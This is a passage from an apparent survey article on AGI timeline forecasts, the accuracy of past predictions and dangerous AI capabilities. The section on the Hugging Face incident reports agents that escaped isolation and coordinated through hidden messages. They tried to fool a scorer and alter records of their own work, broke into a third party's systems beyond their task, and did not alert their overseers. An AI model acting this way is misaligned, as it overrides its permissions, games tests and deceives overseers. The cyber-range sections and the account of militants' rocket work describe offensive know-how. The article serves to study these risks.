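| Kanchwala, on Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
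| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, another 30% before 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most 5 times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
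| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The AI Futures Project and Todd both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The LEAP question has no such condition, so a panelist who expects a long pause or a war over Taiwan has a reason to give a later date.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, thought there was a 50% chance that automated researchers would arrive before 2029. Three months later, everyone in the group thought 2027 was likely. The biggest reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November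 had been less than 4%.

They then kept only the simulations that reproduced the 1.7 figure, and in those the median date for automated researchers was February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly. Several simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest came from extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity.

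Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they are less independent than they look. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. At the low end, the group's August forecasts would need much less revision.

Lifland and colleagues could not work out why their model had been so wrong. They also said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. The model had given November's result less than a 4% chance, and its simulations were then filtered to match that result, so it isn't a strong guide to the following November. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the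 baseline rather than a possibility.

The heads of the leading companies had been making similar predictions for longer. Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that if the trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. These executives have a commercial interest in sounding confident, but they also see models that outsiders don't. Todd (2026) finds in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they were only a little too optimistic about the previous 18 months.

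### What the median of 2050 means

The LEAP median of 2050 assumes that AGI, as the panel defines it, will exist before 2100, and the typical expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but they put the typical expert's chance of AGI by 2035 below 20%. Todd's odds of transformative AI before 2036 add up to 70%, though 80,000 Hours says elsewhere only that the chance of AGI by 2035 seems higher than 50%.

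The panelists were also predicting what more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree on. Experts may still disagree about whether AGI exists after a system has met the definition, so this probably makes the forecast date a little later. Readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving a similar question, about what panelists would choose. That mistake is less likely here because the AGI question asks directly for a probability.

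The experts answered in April and May, before AI's mathematical results in October and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some would presumably answer differently now. Superforecasters had already changed their forecasts a lot since 2022. In a tournament that year, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050.

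### Why the dates are decades apart

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different things. An automated AI researcher has to master one occupation, and a company can use it without selling it. LEAP's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, including those whose work leaves few records for a model to learn from, so just one occupation that is hard to automate would delay it. Someone could consistently expect the automated researcher in 2028 and LEAP's AGI in 2045.

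That needs explaining, though, if automated researchers would quickly make AI better at everything else. The AI Futures Project thinks they would. According to 80,000 Hours, the project had expected AI to outperform human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after AI could replace a company's coders. People who doubt this feedback loop expect AI progress to keep depending on more chips, more data and human judgement.

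This disagreement matters most after about 2028, when growth in computing is likely to slow. Suppose two forecasters differ by a factor of a million over how much effective compute AGI requires. Their predicted AGI dates are less than 6 years apart if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, but nearly 19 years apart if it grows only 2.1-fold a year, the slowest rate considered earlier. So a forecaster who expects a slowdown and doubts that AI can make up for it can predict AGI decades later than someone with a similar view of today's models.

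Forecasters also differ widely in how much they trust trend lines. The median LEAP expert gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it an even chance by 2028. The best models were at 3 hours in September 2026. Reaching 8 hours would take 1.4 more doublings, or about 6 months at the recent rate and 10 months at the older one. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they gave the trend little weight. Todd, by contrast, extends the trend to month-long tasks in 2028.

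Extending the trend isn't obviously the more sensible choice. Naam argues that forecasters had to build models without real-world data and should now switch to the data that OpenAI and Google have released, which show much shorter horizons. But on an exponential trend, even a tenfold gap is only 3.3 doublings, a delay of 13 months at one doubling every 4 months. Forecasts would differ by decades only if messy work also improves much more slowly than tidy work, or depends on something that today's methods can't supply.

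### The case for long timelines

A long AGI timeline now often means 20 or 30 years. According to 80,000 Hours, Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* is probably the most influential argument against near-term AGI, but Erdil still expects AI to transform society eventually. Yann LeCun, long one of the best-known critics of language models, said in 2025 that AGI was "several years" away.

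On this view, AI will become superhuman at programming, mathematics and other tasks with clear answers, but most professional jobs also involve working out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and remembering years of context. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train AI for such work, and pretraining data contain few examples of it. AI might improve at it slowly, or start so far behind that it can't catch up in four more years.

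A slowdown could then prolong itself. Once AI had taken over the tasks with checkable answers, revenue would stop growing. Free models would catch up with the best commercial ones and push down profits. Companies would struggle to pay for larger training runs, which would delay progress on the work AI still couldn't do.

There was no sign of this in 2026. Revenue from the leading models was growing faster than in 2025, and AI also got better at some work without clear answers. In January the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output "garbage" after the first few sentences, but by May he said that agents were doing in hours or days work that usually takes people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. This is one executive's account, but he had recently been dismissive. In March *The New York Times* found that most people preferred AI's writing to that of authors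 such as Cormac McCarthy.

Neither example involves running a long project with shifting goals. METR's November tests came closer to this disputed kind of work, and models did badly at designing useful evaluations. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues found newer models improving at the same work, so the evidence from 2026 better supports the claim that AI is weak here than the claim that it will stay weak.

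In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the related objection that AI won't be able to learn most jobs without continual learning, the ability to keep building skill from experience, and that this may require a major breakthrough. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable after a year, because they learn how the workplace runs and which mistakes to avoid. A language model can keep notes, but its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't build up skill from its own experience in the same way. It also needs far more examples than a person to learn something new.

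80,000 Hours estimates that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the Transformer have come about every ten years. If they come at random at that rate, there is a 39% chance of at least one within five years and a 63% chance within ten. The next one might also have nothing to do with continual learning. This would make AGI in the late 2030s or later quite plausible, even with rapid progress on everything else.

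Developers may not need a breakthrough, because models can take in much more text at once than GPT-4 could, look up facts in a database, and be retrained regularly. In their "progress continues" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that these methods come reasonably close to learning on the job. They also describe a variant in which the methods fall short, and AI tends to fail at tasks that depend on lasting knowledge that wasn't in its training data.

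Developments in 2026 gave the reply some support but did not settle the matter. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours from the screen images alone, which 80,000 Hours considers roughly human level. Claude 3.7 had been terrible at Pokémon in early 2025. The newer model must have kept track of a long task, but a game with fixed rules is much easier to learn than an office job. According to thezvi, Dwarkesh Patel was among those who shortened their timelines after METR's assessment.

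Another argument for long timelines is that thinking alone may achieve less than AI researchers expect. Much innovation comes from making things and seeing what goes wrong, so AI may need capable robots, or years of use across the economy, before it can speed up science in general. The mathematical results of 2026 are little evidence against this, since mathematics needs no laboratory. They are also little evidence about AI research, where experiments run on computers. If this argument is right but the feedback loop works anyway, AI could become far better than people at improving software while factories, hospitals and most laboratories changed slowly.

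## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

The accuracy of earlier forecasts can help in choosing between these. Since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and recently its revenue too. They have done less badly on the wider economy, where few expected much change by now. Some company leaders, though, have predicted dates that were too early.

### A mathematics test that fell three years early

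In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems that Steinhardt's group had collected from mathematics competitions.

When the forecasters made their predictions, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. They predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Google announced a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they predicted 57% and the best model scored 68%. The forecasters had considered both results extremely unlikely. They overestimated progress on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether a model recognises pictures altered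 to fool it.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which explains part of the miss but probably not most of it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, yet it gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score above 50% on MATH by *2026*.

A year later some forecasters had learned from this. Steinhardt registered a forecast for June 2023, and the results fell well within his ranges. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was slightly above the middle. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, however, was 72.5%, well below GPT-4's score of 86.4%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt suggests that AI experts do much better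 when they write down a number than when they give an opinion in casual conversation.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. The table shows how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually happened:

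| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters may not have known about the latest results. In the first round they gave a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, even though Google reported a score of 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Google's result.

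Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. That looks more like general optimism among experts about their own fields than special insight into AI.

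The typical forecaster in each group did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, but it did not clearly beat the formula. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which such a formula predicts well, so the result supports extending trends over two or three years more than over ten.

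### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the following year. Most of the 421 who answered had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
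|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
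| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents already expected very fast progress, and they were roughly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but their revenue forecasts would have been too low even with the correct one. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents assumed it would double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion. It actually grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion.

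People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in the survey than those who expected it later. Someone can expect high benchmark scores without expecting human-level AI by 2030 if they think benchmarks have little to do with most jobs.

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, came third, although she overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. She noted that people usually accuse forecasters of the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

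Cotra then published predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They run to 31 December, but several are already clear:

- She predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model reached 174 in November.
- She predicted revenue of $110 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. The first two alone had reached $100 billion by July, so this will probably be too low.
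- She predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16, so nobody may ever be able to score this one.
- She thought AI would probably learn to play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old, and it did.
- She thought AI would probably *not* be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After October's solutions to important open problems, that looks plainly wrong.

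She was about 80% sure of each item on her lists of tasks, so she expected to get some wrong. People she trusts will judge some of the items, such as organising a 100-guest wedding. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. This had not happened by October, when Anthropic's staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant.

### Todd's scorecard

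In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) ranks several groups by how well they predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

In forecasts made for the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%, close to saturating the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

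Most panelists expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies may instead have been too high.

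Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected scores to rise by the same number of points each year, when early scores tend to grow by a constant multiple. If scores doubled from 2% to 4% in one year, a later model at 10% is more likely to reach 20% the next year than 12%.

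The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict something like it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

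### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote the story. He left in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel.

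The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity by about 2030. Vice President JD Vance mentioned the scenario in an interview, and Marcus called it a work of fiction. The scenario follows the course of events the group considered most likely, which is not the same as a median forecast. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

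*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would reach a value of $500 billion in June, which happened in October. In the scenario, one company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real leaders were at most about two months apart. But OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and the scenario's description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable held up well.

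The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that even the 65% figure relied too heavily on benchmarks and data centres. The measure that matters most to the story is how much AI speeds up AI research, and there the authors put the actual result at just 17% of what they had predicted.

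By then they had moved their dates back. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported in January that they now expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had pushed back their dates over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

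The forecast dates soon moved earlier again, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why that April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Based on METR's revised tasks and the newest models, they estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon required for a fully automated programmer from three years to one. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

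In August Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. They had been wrong about the Chinese government merging its country's AI projects by mid-2026 and about how well American companies would protect themselves against hackers. Their largest error was about public concern, which had barely changed in the survey they used. But revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the fictional company OpenBrain earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

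From METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimate was a 1.7-fold speedup of all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, which AI had not sped up. The scenario's figure, 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, covers only software research. If computing power grows 4-fold a year and algorithms would improve 3-fold without AI's help, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires software progress to be about 2.6 times as fast, which is more than the scenario's 1.9.

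The scenario therefore looked worst on this measure in February and best on it nine months later. The change is probably partly real and partly due to measurement. In February the main evidence on AI's usefulness was METR's first trial with programmers, which was discouraging. METR (2026), a follow-up published later that month, was more favourable, but for returning participants the confidence interval ran from 38% less time with AI to 9% more. November's figure is also very uncertain and comes from a single company. Other close observers had missed the change too. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

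### Forecasts that were too fast

Predicted dates that proved too early have come most often from company leaders. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said AI was six to twelve months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish, as Observer (2026) reports. AI looks unlikely to reach that point by January 2027, when the twelve months end. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them. But the head of Anthropic's coding product had said in January that AI was writing practically all of Anthropic's code. Amodei's forecast seems to have gone wrong on the parts of the job beyond writing code.

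Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* considers this unlikely. The author gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made predictions that people could check before then.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away.

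Predictions about jobs are harder to score because few include a number and a date. Observer's columnist reads *AI 2027* as placing economic disruption at the end of 2026 and argues that it started sooner, in entry-level jobs. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026. Most forecasters had expected no such effect by then, though anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026 was wrong.

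Forecasters have underestimated both AI's test scores and what customers will pay for AI. They have overestimated agents for ordinary consumers, how quickly AI would change AI research during 2025, and how much the public would worry. The common summary, that they underrate test scores and overrate economic effects, is therefore only half right.

### Why the next error could go the other way

There are several reasons to be careful about using this record to move every forecast forward by a few years.

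Forecasters who were wrong about FrontierMath, programming and time horizons had mostly failed to foresee that reasoning models would improve so quickly and keep doing so, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones. An older forecast by Cotra shows how much a single number can matter. Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that Cotra was about right on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 4-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

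Scoring forecasts before they are due also makes forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast that is too slow can be proven wrong early, while one that is too optimistic can't be until its date has passed. The researchers who answered "2054" were proven wrong within two years, but if that date had been too optimistic, we wouldn't have known until 2054. Much of Todd's evidence has this problem, because the forecasts were scored in October and many were for December or later. The AI Digest survey avoids it because every question came due on the same day. Its benchmark results are much more balanced, with two forecasts about right, two too low and one too high.

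Forecasters also react to their mistakes. Cotra thinks she used to underestimate progress on benchmarks, but she overestimated it for 2025. *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines during 2025, partly because progress was behind its scenario, and shortened them again in 2026. Adjusting current forecasts for past caution may therefore repeat a correction that forecasters have already made.

The conditions behind the recent errors may not last. Companies could expand reinforcement learning from almost nothing only once, and the supply of chips will probably grow more slowly from about 2028. Forecasters who have learned to expect fast progress could then be too optimistic for years, as the tournament's experts were about hydrogen. Faster automation of AI research would speed progress up, and we can't determine from past scores which effect will be larger.

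Predicting developments in AI can be hard even one year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100, so a good short-term record is not much help in judging who is right about catastrophe. More of the questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance.

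## Which dangerous abilities have appeared since GPT-4?

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), published two months after GPT-4's release, Shevlane and colleagues listed the abilities they thought developers should test for. These include attacking computer systems, helping people get weapons, making long plans, breaking out of the system a model runs on, recognising tests, and deceiving people. By December 2026 the best models had shown nearly all of these to some degree, though the public evidence about weapons was limited.

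Shevlane and colleagues distinguished testing whether a model has a dangerous ability from testing whether it is inclined to use it. Most locksmiths, for example, could burgle a house but don't. Whether a model causes harm also depends on who uses it and how well others can defend themselves.

### Attacking computer networks

In the 2023 tests by the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 agents could find a password in a file system but botched a phishing attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

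On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no planted route for the attacker to discover. The models started with a network connection and no login details, and had to take administrative control of the research division's computers without being told how.

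The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

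These results aren't luck, but they don't establish near-perfect reliability. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on average would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about 7% of the time. All the runs were also on the same network.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect how the public versions behave. The network had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first.

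Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, and Help Net Security says better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

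A separate test suggests that the absence of defenders matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the model scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. The large improvement in breaking into networks may therefore not extend to networks that people are monitoring. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

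OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The AISI result nearly fits that description, though it took place in a simulation and the setup error helped.

There are also signs of harm outside the laboratory. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after an attack that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. It isn't clear how much AI did in these attacks.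 "AI-assisted" could cover anything from drafting emails with a chatbot to leaving the whole attack to agents, and victims may now be looking harder for signs of AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient, but doesn't expect it to change their goals much.

### Helping with biological weapons

In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 people with training in biology worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, while others had only the internet. The GPT-4 group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

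By May 2025 developers were less sure that their models were harmless in this respect. Anthropic (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it and added stricter protections against its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It called these protections a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

Such tests can show that a model gives good answers or helps people write better plans, but not that a beginner could then obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and make something that spreads. Nobody can safely test that directly. Developers also have good reason to keep the details of these tests secret, which makes the conclusions hard to check.

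According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, which cites *The Washington Post*, militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools to work on guidance software for rockets but never got a working weapon. Claude refused many of their requests but answered some. When a test of a guided rocket failed, the militants asked Claude what had gone wrong. Since the safeguards didn't block every request, the militants failed partly because rockets are hard to build. A future model might be better at explaining a failed test.

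Blaise Metreweli, who heads the British intelligence agency MI6, said in December that the agency was tracking the possibility that people would use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, which she called an emerging risk. None of these accounts describes a biological attack in which AI helped.

### Acting alone for long periods

Time horizons measure how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete, and they have grown from four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours. The AISI runs show that models can now also work alone for long periods and still reach their goal. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days. AISI first found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, and it says that models released since then are improving even faster.

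The 2023 list's standard for planning was that a model's plans had to work in new settings without much trial and error. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This meets the requirement for new settings better than the requirement for little trial and error, because experimenting is partly trial and error. The test also had one fixed goal and a clear sign of success, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could run a project whose aims keep changing.

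### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2023 list also included breaking out of a local environment, which ARC's agents had not come close to doing. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents did this during a test.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could attack software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks on the benchmark's own targets. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

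METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, most of which had been given impossible tasks by mistake, found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents soon worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found them, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records of their own work. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully just by submitting the answers.

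The agents then used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, according to OpenAI (2026). They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, and about 700 of them helped break into it. OpenAI initially said the agents were after the test solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

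Hugging Face's staff detected the attack and stopped it without knowing where it came from. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff used a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

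This is in one way stronger evidence of ability than the Zero Energy result, because the network was real and someone was defending it. The defenders won, but only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through the company's systems.

The evidence about the agents' inclinations is harder to interpret. OpenAI had asked for attacks and removed the safeguards, so it isn't surprising that the agents attacked something. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that it was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but kept using its access. A few considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

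The 700 attackers were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched. An impossible task and contact with other agents in the same position seem to have contributed a great deal to the attack, so we can't infer from the incident how the same models would behave in ordinary use. METR's evidence is also incomplete. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

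The incident supports part of AGI-risk researchers' argument about power. The agents had the narrow aim of passing a test, which was enough reason for them to gain access to new systems, recruit each other and hide what they had done. But the incident is little evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, because OpenAI describes the agents as "hyperfocused" on the benchmark.

### Recognising tests

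Researchers measured GPT-4's situational awareness mostly with questions about how OpenAI had built it. Newer models can apply such knowledge while they work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were in a test and based their plans on a mistaken idea of how it would be scored.

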